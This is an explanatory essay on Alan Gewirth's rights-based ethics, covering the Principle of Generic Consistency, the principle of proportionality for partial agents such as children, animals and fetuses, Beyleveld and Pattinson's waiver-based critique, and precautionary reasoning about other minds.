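# Degrees of agency and the protection owed to less capable agents in Alan Gewirth's ethics

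## How does Gewirth argue from action to rights?

Alan Gewirth (1912–2004) was an American moral philosopher who spent most of his career at the University of Chicago. In *Reason and Morality* (1978), he tried to prove, from little more than the fact that people act for purposes, that everyone who acts has equal rights to freedom and well-being. He also claimed that beings with only some of the capacities that action requires, such as young children and animals, have the same rights, but only in part. This ties a being's rights to capacities that come in degrees, and some agents could have them to a greater degree than humans do. If an animal has weaker claims on humans because it is less capable, an agent far more capable than any human, artificial or not, might conclude that humans have only weak claims on it. Whether Gewirth's view allows that conclusion depends on how the original proof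 works.

Gewirth disagreed with the many twentieth-century analytic philosophers who, according to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Alan Gewirth (1912-2004)*, thought that moral statements only expressed the speaker's attitudes and so could be neither true nor false. He also thought that action offered a way around Hume's Law, the principle that no conclusion about what ought to be the case follows from premises about what is the case. He starts from judgments that agents cannot help making about their own actions and works out what those judgments commit them to, rather than inferring what agents deserve from facts about them.

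### Agents and what they need

Action in Gewirth's sense is voluntary and purposive. It is voluntary when the one who acts controls her behaviour by her own unforced choice and knows the relevant circumstances. It is purposive when she acts for the sake of some end that she thinks worth achieving. A sneeze is neither. An agent is a being that acts in this way, or that can and is disposed to. Gewirth's own phrase was "prospective purposive agent", and *If You Can Understand This Essay, Then You Have Moral Rights* explains the word "prospective" with a homely case: someone who goes to the fridge because she wants orange juice is acting for a purpose, and when she later falls into a deep sleep she has not stopped being an agent. (A newborn is in a different position from the sleeper, because it has yet to acquire the capacities at all.)

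This definition does not refer to human beings. According to the legal philosopher Deryck Beyleveld, who has also written a book-length defence of Gewirth's argument, it does not presuppose free will either. In *The Principle of Generic Consistency as the Supreme Principle of Human Rights* (2011), he counts behaviour as voluntary if the agent feels herself to be its cause, whether or not determinism is true.

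Agents want very different things, but some conditions help with nearly all of them. A mountaineer and a tomato grower need different skills and equipment, yet neither will get far if she is starving or in chains. Gewirth calls these shared conditions freedom and well-being. Freedom is an agent's actual control over what she does. Violence, coercion and deception can take it away, and so can an addiction or a compulsion. Well-being consists of the abilities and resources that successful action calls for, and it has three levels:

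- Basic well-being covers what an agent needs in order to act at all, such as life, health and food.
- Nonsubtractive well-being covers what she needs in order to keep the capacity she already has. A grower whose tools a thief has taken can still act, but she can do less than she could yesterday.
- Additive well-being covers what she needs in order to extend her capacity, with education as the obvious example.

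Gewirth ranks the levels of goods by how much action depends on them, and he uses this ranking when rights conflict. Beyleveld cautions that although food and shelter are basic needs of human agents, the argument itself uses only the abstract idea of conditions that an agent needs whatever her purposes are. An agent that did not eat would still have basic needs, and careful analysis is needed afterwards to work out what they are for each kind of agent.

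### The argument

The steps run in the first person, since each is a judgment that the agent has to make from her own point of view.

1. I am acting for a purpose, and that purpose is good.
2. Freedom and well-being are conditions of my achieving any purpose, so they are necessary goods for me.
3. I must have freedom and well-being.
4. I have rights to freedom and well-being.
5. I have these rights because I am an agent with purposes that I want to fulfil.
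6. All agents have rights to freedom and well-being.

"Good" in the opening step means only that the agent thinks his purpose is worth pursuing. A burglar who breaks into a house thinks that getting the silver is worth the trouble, even if he agrees that burglary is wrong. The "must" at step 3 is stronger, because the burglar is trying to achieve his purposes and so is demanding the conditions for achieving them, not just observing that certain means lead to certain ends.

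Most of the difficulty lies in getting from that demand to a right. *Can Utilitarianism Justify Any Moral Rights?* gives an indirect proof in an appendix replying to Gewirth's critics. Suppose the burglar denies that he has rights to freedom and well-being. Such rights go together with duties for other people, so he must also deny that others ought to leave his freedom and well-being alone. He must then accept that they may interfere, and therefore that he may end up without freedom and well-being. This contradicts his earlier judgment that he must have them. He cannot give up that judgment while he remains an agent, so he has to give up his denial that he has the rights.

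A right that the burglar claims on this basis is prudential, meaning that it is grounded in his own need as someone with purposes, and is not yet moral. The philosopher Martin Golding objected that he could not understand what a prudential right was. Gewirth answered that people already recognise rights on non-moral grounds, most clearly legal rights, and that philosophers have long accepted a prudential "ought". He also denied that a claim of right depends on prior agreement between the parties. Slaves, for example, have claimed a right to freedom against masters who recognised no such right.

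Golding had a sharper objection, one that Gewirth had already raised against himself in *Reason and Morality*. An amoralist might refuse to use words like "ought" and "right" at all. He would then neither assert nor deny that others ought to leave him alone, so he would not contradict himself. Gewirth replies with a case in which the amoralist's life is threatened. The amoralist believes that there is exactly one thing he can do to survive, and that he is able to do it. Unless he is hardly rational at all, he will think that he ought to do it. He must then think that he ought to be free to do it, which for Gewirth means that other people ought not to stop him. So he is applying "ought" to others after all. He regards their non-interference as owed to him, and to regard something as owed to oneself is to claim a right to it.

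Step 5 gives the agent's reason for claiming the rights, which is simply that he is an agent. According to Gewirth's sufficiency argument, an agent who based the claim on something narrower, such as his race or merit, would have to admit that he would lack the rights without that quality, and step 4 forbids any agent to admit this. In the last step, consistency requires the agent to extend the claim to others. If being an agent is a good enough reason for the burglar to have the rights, it is a good enough reason for the householder, so he has to accept that she has the same rights against him. The claim then becomes a moral one, because it upholds other people's interests as well as his own.

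Gewirth sums up the result as the Principle of Generic Consistency, or PGC, which requires every agent to respect in her actions "the generic rights of your recipients as well as of yourself". Recipients are those whom an action affects. The generic rights are the rights to freedom and well-being, called "generic" because they correspond to the features that all action shares. Besides not interfering with others' freedom and well-being, an agent must help others to have them when they cannot secure them by their own efforts and she can help without comparable loss to herself.

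### What "dialectically necessary" means

If Gewirth's argument works, it establishes that every agent must think that agents have rights, but not, strictly, that they do have them. Gewirth called such a judgment dialectically necessary, meaning that an agent cannot reject it without denying that she is an agent. According to the Encyclopedia of Ethics entry *Gewirth, Alan* (1992), the method is dialectical because it starts from the agent's own beliefs and claims, and necessary because these belong to the structure of action and not to anyone's particular outlook.

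Some people judge that orange juice is worth having, and someone who stops making that judgment is no less an agent. But suppose a person wants the juice, knows that she can get it only by opening the fridge, and yet sees no reason either to open the fridge or to give up on the juice. Beyleveld holds that someone who does not accept that she must either take the necessary means to her purpose or abandon it has not understood what acting is. That principle is dialectically necessary, and Gewirth claims that the equal rights of all agents are too, though the argument for them is longer.

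Düwell, Graf Keyserlingk and Richter (2026), in *Rights-Based Ethics*, show how ambitious Gewirth's argument is by comparing it with John Rawls's theory of justice. Rawls asks what principles people would choose if they did not know their own place in society, so he also reasons from the standpoint of someone deliberating. But a fully rational person could decline to choose under Rawls's conditions, whereas nobody who is deciding what to do can decline to be an agent.

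The equality of rights in step 6 has this standing. A powerful agent that accepts the argument cannot treat equal rights as a local human custom, because it would arrive at them by reasoning about its own purposes. Because the argument starts from an agent's purposes, it applies directly only to agents and gives no immediate reason to think that a being that falls short of agency has any rights.

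### What a right does for its holder

Whether such a being could have rights depends partly on what rights are for. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes two long-standing views. Will theorists think that a right gives its holder control over someone else's duty. The owner of a computer, for example, can forbid others to touch it or let them, and her right consists in that control. Interest theorists think that a right serves to protect or advance its holder's interests, whether or not she can control anything. The two theories differ most over infants, animals and adults in a coma. These have interests, so on the interest theory they can have rights, but they cannot control anyone's duty, so on the will theory they have none.

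Beyleveld interprets the generic rights according to the will theory of rights. As he reads the argument, an agent need only hold that others must not, against her will, damage her capacity to act. She does not contradict herself if she accepts the damage or even causes it, so she can waive her right. This reading fits competent adults well, but it makes it hard to say that a small child or a dog has some share of the same right.

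### A fixed status and variable capacities

Many philosophers reject Gewirth's argument, most often because they do not see why an agent who needs something must claim a right to it, or why claiming that right would require her to recognise anyone else's. The dispute is unresolved, but the question of degrees arises only for someone who accepts the PGC, so this report assumes that the argument succeeds.

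Gewirth's argument appears to leave no room for degrees, since a person has the generic rights because she is an agent, and she either is one or is not. But his definition of an agent requires control over one's behaviour, knowledge of the relevant circumstances, and the pursuit of purposes that one regards as good. Adults differ in self-control and differ a great deal in what they know, and children acquire all of these abilities slowly, with no single moment at which they have them. Arval Morris, one of Gewirth's commentators, concluded that the theory amounted to an "elitist conception of human rights" because it allotted rights according to how much agency a person had at a given time.

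Gewirth replied that Morris had mistaken the ground of the rights. People differ in their abilities, but an agent claims the generic rights as someone with purposes that she wants to fulfil, and this is "an absolute quality, not varying in degree". A brilliant planner and a poor one therefore have equal rights. In the same reply, though, Gewirth allowed that people whose mental disabilities leave them short of the abilities required to be agents have the generic rights in proportion to the abilities they do have.

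So a person's generic rights increase with their abilities only up to a certain threshold. Nothing in the abilities themselves seems to change at that point. A person just below the threshold may differ less from a person just above it than either does from a professor of philosophy, yet on Gewirth's view the professor has the same generic rights as the person just above it and more than the person just below it.

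## What does the principle of proportionality give to partial agents?

Gewirth extends his argument below the threshold by adding a premise, the principle of proportionality. If a quality Q justifies having certain rights R, and Q comes in degrees in the respect that justifies R, then the degree to which someone has R "is proportional to or varies with the degree to which Q is had" (*Reason and Morality*, quoted in Beyleveld and Pattinson 2000, *Precautionary Reason as a Link to Moral Action*). Gewirth adds that if x units of Q justify having x units of R, then y units of Q justify having y units of R.

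Hourly pay works like this. Hours of work justify wages, and someone who works half the hours gets half the money. To apply the principle to rights, Gewirth puts "being an agent" in the place of Q and "the generic rights" in the place of R:

1. Being an agent justifies having the generic rights in full.
2. Some beings have the abilities that agency requires, but to a lesser degree than an agent has them.
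3. Where a quality justifies a right and varies in the relevant respect, the right varies with it.
4. So these beings have the generic rights to a lesser degree.

Step 1 comes from the sufficiency argument. Step 2 seems to conflict with Gewirth's reply to Morris, in which he said that the ground of the generic rights does not vary in degree. He deals with this by comparing agency with age. A person either is eighteen or is not, but a child of twelve is closer to eighteen than a child of six. In the same way, a being can be closer to agency or further from it without being partly an agent. The practical abilities that vary in degree are self-control, knowledge of the relevant circumstances, and reasoned reflection on one's purposes.

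The comparison with age also shows why the principle includes the condition about the relevant respect. If a country lets people vote at eighteen, a twelve-year-old does not get two-thirds of a vote, because although age varies in degree, all that matters for voting is whether someone has reached eighteen. Gewirth warned that his principle is true only when properly interpreted, and that the most likely mistakes concern what Q is and in what respect it varies. How the principle applies to partial agents therefore depends on whether agency justifies rights in the way that age justifies a vote or in the way that hours worked justify pay. Gewirth thinks that below the threshold, rights vary with the degree of agency, as pay varies with hours, and his critics mostly attack this claim.

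### Whom the principle covers

Gewirth applies the principle to young children, people with severe mental disabilities, non-human animals and fetuses. All are partial agents because they have some of what agency requires but not enough, and they fall short for different reasons. A three-year-old pursues what she wants, but she knows little about the consequences of her actions and cannot easily stop herself. She will probably become an agent within some years. An adult with a severe mental disability may have similar abilities but no prospect of gaining more. A dog has simple purposes and will never reflect on them. Gewirth thought that a fetus has no purposes and has the abilities of an agent only as a remote potential.

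Partial agents fall below a low threshold. *Challenging the principle of proportionality* (2016), an article in the *Journal of Medical Ethics*, attributes to Gewirth the view that the capacity to exercise agency to some minimal degree is enough to justify at least a prima facie right not to be killed. A prima facie right holds unless something weightier overrides it. Most adults have this minimal capacity, and the principle of proportionality applies to beings that lack it.

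### Why the principle has to be necessarily true

Gewirth supports the principle by saying that it pervades traditional doctrines of distributive justice, which concern how a society should share out goods and burdens. James Hill, another commentator, supposed in 1984 that an agent would accept the principle for this reason and because it was rational to do so.

Beyleveld and Pattinson reply that such grounds are too weak for Gewirth's purpose. He claims that every agent must grant partial rights to partial agents, or else deny that it is itself an agent, so his argument cannot use a premise that an agent is free to reject. Suppose an agent accepts the PGC but says that proportional sharing is just one tradition among others, and that it prefers a rule that gives nothing to beings below the threshold. If the principle of proportionality is only traditional or reasonable, the agent can say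 this without contradicting itself, and a child's rights then depend on the agent's choice of tradition. Gewirth must therefore hold that the principle is necessarily true. Beyleveld, in *The moral status of the human embryo and fetus*, attributes this position to him and calls the principle analytic, meaning true because of what its terms mean.

The appeal of the principle of proportionality is fairly easy to see. Suppose that Q is the whole reason anyone has R, and that the amount of Q matters to its being a reason. Then someone with less Q has less of the reason for R. It would be strange to accept this and still insist that she has as much of R as everyone else, or that she has none.

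But this supports only part of what Gewirth wrote. Beyleveld and Pattinson agree that, when Q justifies R and varies in the relevant respect, the degree to which someone has R must be a function of the degree to which she has Q. They deny that the two must increase in equal steps. Gewirth's phrase "proportional to or varies with" covers many functions, but his rule about units allows only one.

### A child at 40 and a dog at 15

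An invented scale makes the difference easier to see. Suppose that a single score combines self-control, knowledge and reflection on purposes, and that a being counts as an agent from 100 upwards. A young child scores 40 and a dog scores 15. On the rule about units, the child has 40 per cent of an agent's rights and the dog 15 per cent. Here is what they would have if the share of rights were instead the square of the share of abilities, or its square root:

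| Score | Equal steps | Square | Square root |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 (dog) | 15% | 2% | 39% |
| 40 (child) | 40% | 16% | 63% |
| 100 (agent) | 100% | 100% | 100% |

In every column, a being with more of the abilities has more of the rights, and an agent has all of them. But the child's share of the rights is about seven times the dog's in one column and less than twice the dog's in another. The meaning of the terms doesn't determine which column an agent should use. Even a rule that gives no rights to a being that scores below 100 and full rights to one that scores 100 or more is a function of the score. Beyleveld and Pattinson think this is the right rule for the generic rights, because they deny that a partial agent can have any part of them.

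A single score also hides differences among a person's abilities. A man with a mental disability may be able to decide where to live and what to eat, but unable to follow the terms of a loan. Averaging these abilities would give him too little say over his meals and too much over the loan. A child's age is a rough guide to what she can manage, but there is no comparable guide for a disabled adult. So the scale is useful for illustrating the principle, but it would be a poor tool for deciding what an actual person may do.

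### What 40 per cent of a right could be

Forty per cent of a right to freedom is much harder to define than 40 per cent of a week's wages, and it could mean at least three things.

The principle could mean that a partial agent, such as a child, has some of an agent's rights in full and none of the others. Beyleveld reads Gewirth this way in *The moral and legal status of the human embryo*: a being with some but not all of the features of agency has some but not all of an agent's rights. For this to work, each feature has to bring a particular right with it. The ability to feel pain might bring a right against injury, for example, and the ability to plan ahead might bring a right to make contracts. Other features are harder to match to a right. Very early in pregnancy, an embryo reaches a point after which it can no longer split into twins. Every human agent has passed this point, since an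 agent has to be one individual, but it is hard to think of a right that an embryo would gain by passing it. There are also too few rights to divide in proportion. Gewirth has only two generic rights, or four if each level of well-being counts separately, so a being with 40 per cent of the features of agency could not have exactly 40 per cent of the rights.

It could also mean that the child has the same rights as an adult, but with a narrower scope. Her right to freedom would cover which game to play and, before long, which friends to have, but not whether to go to school.

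Or it could mean that the child's rights cover everything an adult's do but carry less weight, so smaller opposing considerations can override them.

These readings can permit the same actions in practice, but they differ about what a parent is doing when she makes a sick child swallow medicine the child refuses. If the child has fewer rights and lacks the right to refuse treatment, the parent overrides no right. The same is true if the child has a right to freedom whose scope does not extend to medical decisions. But if the child's right has less weight, it still covers the refusal, and the parent overrides it for the sake of something more important. She then needs a good enough reason each time. She could force an antibiotic on the child but perhaps not a vitamin pill, and she might owe the child an explanation or an apology afterwards.

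The line between having fewer rights and having rights of narrower scope is not sharp. A child who is not allowed to refuse treatment lacks a right if refusing treatment is a separate right, but has a narrower right to freedom if refusal is part of that right. The second description is more natural because Gewirth's list of generic rights is so short. Weight differs from both number and scope, because a right has weight only relative to something that competes with it.

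### Freedom narrows, and well-being is less clear

Gewirth's remarks on freedom best fit the view that a partial agent's right to it is narrower in scope rather than weaker. He ties how much freedom she should have to her ability to use it without endangering her own purposes or other people's, and this test applies to particular kinds of action. A child of five can choose her own clothes without endangering anyone, but she cannot decide when to cross a busy road. As she learns about traffic, that decision comes within her freedom too. Nothing in the test makes her freedom count for less than an adult's within the area she can manage, so on this view adults may not simply override her choice of clothes.

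On Beyleveld and Pattinson's account, Gewirth holds that a fetus has no right to freedom of any kind. They presume this is because a fetus cannot make choices, and it makes no sense to say that a being may act if it cannot act. The scope of the right therefore shrinks to nothing at the bottom of the scale.

Well-being is harder to interpret. Again according to Beyleveld and Pattinson, Gewirth holds that a fetus has a right to the conditions it needs to develop into an agent, chiefly life. This right has minimal weight compared with its mother's rights and gives way when the two conflict, but it gains weight as the pregnancy goes on. Its scope is somewhat narrowed, since it covers only what development requires, but the month-to-month change is in its weight. This is the clearest case in which Gewirth uses the principle to give a right less weight.

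If the same held for children, the results would be hard to accept. Suppose a hospital has one dose of a drug, and an adult and a three-year-old will each die without it. If the child scored 40 for agency and the adult 100, the adult's right to life would outweigh the child's, and the hospital would always have to give him the dose. Gewirth did not draw this conclusion. In *The Community of Rights* (1996) he says that when people have less freedom than others because of their limited abilities, concern for their well-being must be at least equal to concern for everyone else's, and perhaps greater. So the hospital cannot choose the adult on the grounds that he scores higher.

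We can explain greater concern for less capable agents without giving their rights more weight. The PGC already includes a duty to help, so others must do more to fulfil the same right to food for a three-year-old, who can secure almost nothing by her own efforts. But on this account, a child's score of 40 reduces only her right to freedom, not her right to well-being. Gewirth's wording of the principle of proportionality covers "certain rights" in general and provides no basis for treating the two rights differently. He also has to explain why low ability reduces the weight of a fetus's well-being but not a disabled adult's. He could reply that the disabled adult has purposes and the fetus has none, but that would put the dividing line well below the agency threshold, and dogs, which also have purposes, would fall above it.

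Where weight does vary, Gewirth needs a way to combine it with his ranking of goods by how much action depends on them. Suppose a student can pay for an evening course only by leaving his dog's fatal but curable illness untreated. The dog's life is a basic good and the course an additive one, and the dog has a weight of 15 to the student's 100. If the ranking of goods comes first, the dog's life takes priority, and it would do so even if the dog's weight were 1. If the value of each good is multiplied by the weight of the individual it belongs to, the dog's life takes priority only when a basic good counts for more than about 6.7 times (100/15) as much as an additive one. The principle of proportionality does not settle which method is right.

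Beyleveld runs into the same difficulty in his account of conflicts between a pregnant woman and a fetus, although he bases the protection of the fetus on different grounds. He says that when the two differ in only one respect, it is enough to know which ranks higher in that respect. When they differ in several, each factor needs an absolute value on a common scale, and he leaves open whether anyone can assign such values. If nobody can, he would treat only the extreme cases as relatively easy and leave the rest to authorised people who decide in good faith.

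### No upper limit in the rule about units

All these cases lie below 100, but the rule about units has no threshold and puts no limit on y, the amount of the quality that a being has. If y is 40 or 15, the rule gives the shares of the child and the dog. If y is 1,000, it gives ten times the rights of a being that has only just become an agent. Gewirth stops the increase at the threshold, but he gets that limit from the sufficiency argument, not from the principle of proportionality as he words it.

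## Can a partial agent have part of a right?

Beyleveld and Pattinson accept most of Gewirth's theory but make some of the sharpest criticisms of its principle of proportionality. They think that his proof of the PGC succeeds and that agents owe infants, fetuses and animals about as much protection as he supposed. But they deny that any of these beings can have a share of the generic rights. If they are correct, the child who scored 40 on the invented scale has none of an agent's rights, rather than 40 per cent of them.

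### Five numbers out of six

Suppose a lottery pays its jackpot to anyone who matches six numbers. What someone wins for matching five depends on the rules. Some lotteries pay a smaller prize and others pay nothing. Even if there is a smaller prize, it may be a hundredth of the jackpot rather than five-sixths of it.

Gewirth's rule about units does not account for either possibility, so Beyleveld and Pattinson restate the principle with an extra condition. If having a quality Q justifies having some property R, which need not be a right, then the degree to which someone has R is a function of the degree to which she has Q, provided that she can have some R with less Q than full R requires. A lottery with smaller prizes as well as a jackpot meets this condition. One with only a jackpot does not, so its organisers can consistently give nothing to someone who matches five numbers but misses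 the jackpot.

A defender of Gewirth could accept the restatement, because Gewirth already requires Q to vary "in the respect that is relevant" to justifying R, and the condition spells out what that phrase has to mean. But the defender still has to show that the generic rights meet the condition, as the lottery with smaller prizes does. The sufficiency argument establishes that being an agent is enough for having the rights in full, but leaves open whether something less is enough for having them in part. So the objection defeats the rule about units, but it does not prove that a three-year-old or a dog has no rights.

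### Why waiving matters

Beyleveld and Pattinson argue that no one can have just part of a generic right. An agent can waive the benefit of a generic right whenever she likes, as long as she does not neglect her duties to other agents by doing so. A patient who consents to an operation, for example, permits what would otherwise be a serious assault. To waive a protection freely, she has to know roughly what she is giving up and choose to give it up. Beyleveld and Pattinson think this takes all the capacities of an agent. On their view, a being that lacks any of these capacities cannot waive a generic right, so it cannot have even part of one.

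They argue that the will theory of rights, on which a right gives its holder control over someone else's duty, follows from Gewirth's proof, so he can't simply choose a different theory. The agent in the proof claims freedom and well-being as means to her purposes, whatever these are, and doesn't have to value them for their own sake.

A prisoner might refuse food in protest. Food is a basic good, and normally her guards must not withhold it. But if they had a duty to make her eat against her will, a right that she claimed for the sake of her purposes would defeat the purpose she now cares about most. Waiving a right just means releasing others from the duty it imposes, and her refusal releases the guards from their duty to feed her. She therefore waives her right to well-being even if her right to freedom protects her refusal.

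Gewirth's own wording is less definite. In his reply to Golding, Gewirth has the agent conclude that other people "ought at least to refrain" from interfering with his freedom and well-being, with no exception for interference that the agent accepts. Gewirth also describes a right as a justified claim or entitlement that gives other people duties, and does not mention waiving. In Beyleveld's version of the same step, other people must not interfere "against my will" and must help "if I so wish". Beyleveld added these conditions, but the prisoner's case suggests that the proof needs them.

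The proof shows that agents can waive the rights they claim. It doesn't immediately follow that only a being that can waive a right can have one. Whether an infant could have the same right without the power to waive it depends on whether that power is part of the right or something added to it.

### Protections that nobody can waive

Gewirth could concede that an infant has no generic rights in the strict sense and still insist that she has something close to them. Agents would have duties not to harm her and to help her when she is in need, and neither she nor anyone else could release them from these duties. Beyleveld and Pattinson call such protections "quasi-generic rights". They have no objection to infants having these rights, but they deny that the principle of proportionality can show that infants do.

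Their reason is that the principle only determines amounts. It implies that someone who works half the hours earns half the wages, but not that she gets a free lunch. Perhaps she should have one, but that does not follow from her wages. Similarly, the principle might give a partial agent smaller versions of an agent's waivable rights, but it cannot turn them into protections that nobody can waive. Beyleveld calls this mistake the "fallacy of disparateness", Gewirth's own term, which he had used in 1960 for comparisons between things on different levels or in different respects.

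Beyleveld and Pattinson find a similar shift in what Gewirth says about the fetus. They are unsure how he derives its right to develop into an agent, but their best guess is that he starts from an agent's right to additive well-being, which is a right to become more capable than she already is, and gives the fetus a proportionate share. They deny that a right to become an agent in the first place is a smaller amount of that right.

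How damaging this is depends on whether the power to waive is essential to a right. If it is, an infant's protection against injury is a different kind of thing from an adult's. On Gewirth's description of a right as an entitlement that gives other people duties, the two look alike, and the infant merely lacks a power that the adult has. So the charge that quasi-rights differ in kind from rights adds little to the objection about waiving. The point about development is more independent of that objection, because an agent who claims help with the purposes she has is not claiming that others should bring into existence an agent who does not yet have purposes.

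### Protection for the sake of agents

If partial agents have no generic rights, agents might still have reasons to protect them. The PGC tells agents to respect the rights of their recipients, and James Hill asked in "Are Marginal Agents 'Our Recipients'?" whether this covers marginal agents, the beings that fall short of agency. His paper appeared in 1984 in *Gewirth's Ethical Rationalism*, a collection of critical essays edited by Edward Regis. Beyleveld thinks Hill is probably right that non-agents as such have at most a derivative status, meaning that any duty to protect them rests on what is owed to agents.

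Beyleveld gives several examples of derivative protection in his discussion of the fetus, and some of them also apply to infants. Someone who doesn't care what happens to infants may be more likely to disregard the rights of adults. Most people would also suffer great distress if they saw an infant hurt, and causing them that distress can violate their rights. He admits that these claims need evidence, which might differ from one culture to another.

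Derivative protection can be extensive, but it is an unattractive basis for protecting infants. If cruelty to infants never made anyone crueller to adults, and nobody minded it, these two reasons for forbidding it would disappear. Even where they apply, a person who hurts an infant wrongs the surrounding adults rather than the infant.

Beyleveld's "probably" is also important. He claims only that the principle of proportionality fails to show that partial agents matter for their own sake, not that he has proved they cannot.

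### What a ten-year-old can waive

The objection about waiving clearly applies to a newborn, who cannot release anyone from a duty. A ten-year-old is a harder case because she can waive some protections but not others. She can lend her bicycle to a friend, who then does nothing wrong by riding it. She can agree to a wrestling match and so let someone push her over. But she cannot release her parents from their duty to feed her, and her agreement would not justify a surgeon in taking one of her kidneys. Her case might suggest that waiving comes in degrees and that a will-right could come in degrees with it.

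Beyleveld and Pattinson have a good reply in this case, because the ten-year-old is an agent. She lends the bicycle voluntarily, knows what lending is, and does it for a reason, such as wanting to please her friend. This meets Gewirth's low threshold for action. The fact that she cannot consent to losing a kidney does not show that she lacks a right to keep it. Adults are sometimes in the same position. A patient whose surgeon has hidden the risks cannot properly waive her right against the operation, and nobody concludes that she lacks the right. The surgeon ought to have told her the risks because she has that right.

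A three-year-old is a harder case for Beyleveld and Pattinson. She may hand over her biscuit and mean it, then scream for its return a minute later. In *Defending Moral Precaution as a Solution to the Problem of Other Minds*, a reply to two critics, they group children at the early stages of communication with dolphins, whales and some birds, as beings that may or may not behave like agents. They find it unclear whether such beings can release others from duties. They also hold that the capacities needed for agency come in degrees but that the generic rights do not, so they treat the three-year-old's case as one of uncertainty about whether she has reached the threshold for agency.

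But uncertainty seems to be only part of the difficulty. The child's parents may know very well what she understands about biscuits and how long her decisions last, and still be able to say only that she more or less gave the biscuit away. If so, waiving comes in degrees, depending on the subject and on how settled the choice is. The claim that a being must have all the capacities of an agent before it can waive anything would then be too strong.

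This gives Gewirth less than he needs, because the three-year-old has some control over a biscuit years before she has any over her dinner, her medical treatment or her life. If she has a right only to what she can waive, she has a right to the biscuit but not to her dinner. Giesinger (2019) describes the general problem for the will theory, also called the choice theory: if we think of children as incompetent choosers, it is doubtful that they should have the sort of choice the theory requires.

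### Children as a test case

The legal philosopher Neil MacCormick rejected the will theory in "Children's Rights: A Test-Case for Theories of Right" (1976), which Nino (1992) reprinted in *Rights*. MacCormick starts from the claim, which he regards as barely contestable, that children have a right to care, nurture and, where possible, love from birth until they can look after themselves. A baby cannot release her parents from the duty to provide these things. A will theorist could say that the parents have this duty but that it is misleading to say that the baby has a right. H. L. A. Hart, the best-known modern will theorist, had suggested that talk of babies' rights made an idle use of the expression "a right".

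Will theorists usually try to avoid the problem by saying that someone else can control the duty on the child's behalf. MacCormick replies that this person is normally a parent, who also has the duty. A legal system need not let parents release themselves from it, and he sees no moral reason why anyone should be able to release them.

Public officials do not have this kind of control either. When a court takes a child from neglectful parents, it does not waive their duty. It appoints someone else to do what they ought to have done, and it can still punish them for not doing it. Officials who step in earlier do not have a free choice either, since they must provide better care if the child needs it. MacCormick concludes that we must give up either the child's right to care or the will theory, and he gives up the theory. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Children's Rights*,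 the will theory also excludes people with severe mental disabilities, so the same choice arises for them.

MacCormick prefers an account close to the interest theory. He thinks the will theory confuses a right with the legal powers that help to enforce it. The courts have power to intervene because a child has a right to care, so her right cannot consist in that power.

We could treat the power to waive in the same way. An adult would have a protection and the power to waive it, which is useful to her because she usually knows best what her purposes require, while a baby would have only the protection. The prisoner could still refuse food, and the baby would still have a right to milk. The baby's right would be one component of the prisoner's rather than a different kind of right, so in that sense a partial agent could have part of a right.

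### What the interest theory would cost

MacCormick writes for people who already believe that children have rights. He says that anyone who did not recognise a child's right to care would be morally blind. Gewirth, by contrast, has to show that an agent who denies partial agents their rights contradicts himself.

Suppose the householder in the burglar example has a baby. The burglar claims rights because he has purposes, so he has to accept that the householder, who also has purposes, has rights too. But he might agree that rights protect interests and still say that they protect only the interests of agents. To show that he contradicts himself by denying the baby rights, Gewirth would have to show that the burglar must claim rights just because he has interests, since the baby has interests too.

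The sufficiency argument cannot show that an agent must grant the baby rights. It rules out race or merit as the basis of the claim because an agent might lack them and would then have to admit that he had no rights. But every agent has interests, so the burglar will never have to deny his own rights, whether or not he thinks interests are enough for having rights. The interest theory therefore allows the baby to have rights but doesn't require an agent to grant them.

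Evelyn Pluhar tried to extend Gewirth's proof by defining an agent as any being that pursues what it desires, whether or not it can make reasoned choices. The proof starts from the claim that an agent must regard its purposes as good, and Beyleveld objects that this is not true of such a being. A baby who wants milk does not contradict herself if she fails to judge that milk is worth having.

The interest theory also fits badly with proportionality. A newborn's interest in food is no smaller than an adult's, and she depends far more on other people to get it. The right to care that MacCormick relies on is complete at birth and ends when the child can look after herself, so it shrinks as her agency grows. An interest in making one's own decisions, by contrast, plausibly grows with the ability to make them. On this theory, then, a child would have a narrower right to freedom than an adult but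 an equal right to well-being. That is close to Gewirth's own view in *The Community of Rights*, but it would rest on the child's interests rather than on the principle of proportionality.

Gewirth derives equal rights from a quality that all agents have equally, having purposes they want to fulfil. Adults' interests differ in number and strength, so if he based rights on interests instead of agency, he would also need a new argument for the equality of agents.

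Beyleveld and Pattinson point out that the PGC would have to change if partial agents had partial generic rights. It would require agents to grant rights to every being in proportion to how close it is to agency, instead of equal rights to all agents. The proof extends an agent's claim for himself to other agents, and it does not lead to a proportional principle. So they leave the PGC as it is and look at how agents apply it. An agent has to judge which beings are agents, and it can be wrong.

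## Can uncertainty about who is an agent justify the protection instead?

An agent who follows Gewirth's proof can be sure that it is an agent itself, but not that anyone else is. It knows directly that it has purposes and chooses how to pursue them, but it can observe only the behaviour of others. A machine with no mind could in principle behave just as a person does, and watching it for longer would not reveal the difference. Beyleveld and Pattinson use this uncertainty to explain what agents owe to children, fetuses and animals.

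### The sceptic and her neighbour

A sceptic could accept the PGC but think it makes no practical difference, because she owes rights to all agents and, for all she knows, she is the only one. Beyleveld and Pattinson point out that she could hardly live by this view, since she could not claim a right against anyone or even argue with anyone. They add that her doubt would undermine every other moral theory just as much as Gewirth's. But neither point proves her wrong, so they grant her doubt and argue that she must respect other people's rights anyway.

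Suppose she has a neighbour. If she treats him as an agent and he is really a mindless automaton, she gives up some things she was free to do, such as taking his car, but she denies no agent its rights. If she treats him as an automaton and he is really an agent, she does deny an agent its rights. The argument then runs:

1. The sceptic cannot know whether her neighbour is an agent.
2. Wrongly denying that he is one would violate the PGC, and wrongly supposing that he is one would not.
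3. The PGC binds her without exception, so taking an avoidable risk of violating it is itself a violation.
4. Her neighbour behaves like an agent, so she can treat him as one. She can ask his permission, for example, and hold him to his promises.
5. She must therefore treat him as an agent.

This does not show that the neighbour is an agent. He is an ostensible agent, a being that behaves as an agent would, whether or not it is one. For practical purposes, the sceptic must take the probability that the neighbour is an agent to be 1 and grant him the generic rights in full. Beyleveld and Pattinson describe the argument as a version of Pascal's Wager, which recommends belief in God as the safer bet. Unlike Pascal's, their version relies on a moral requirement to make one mistake worse than the other.

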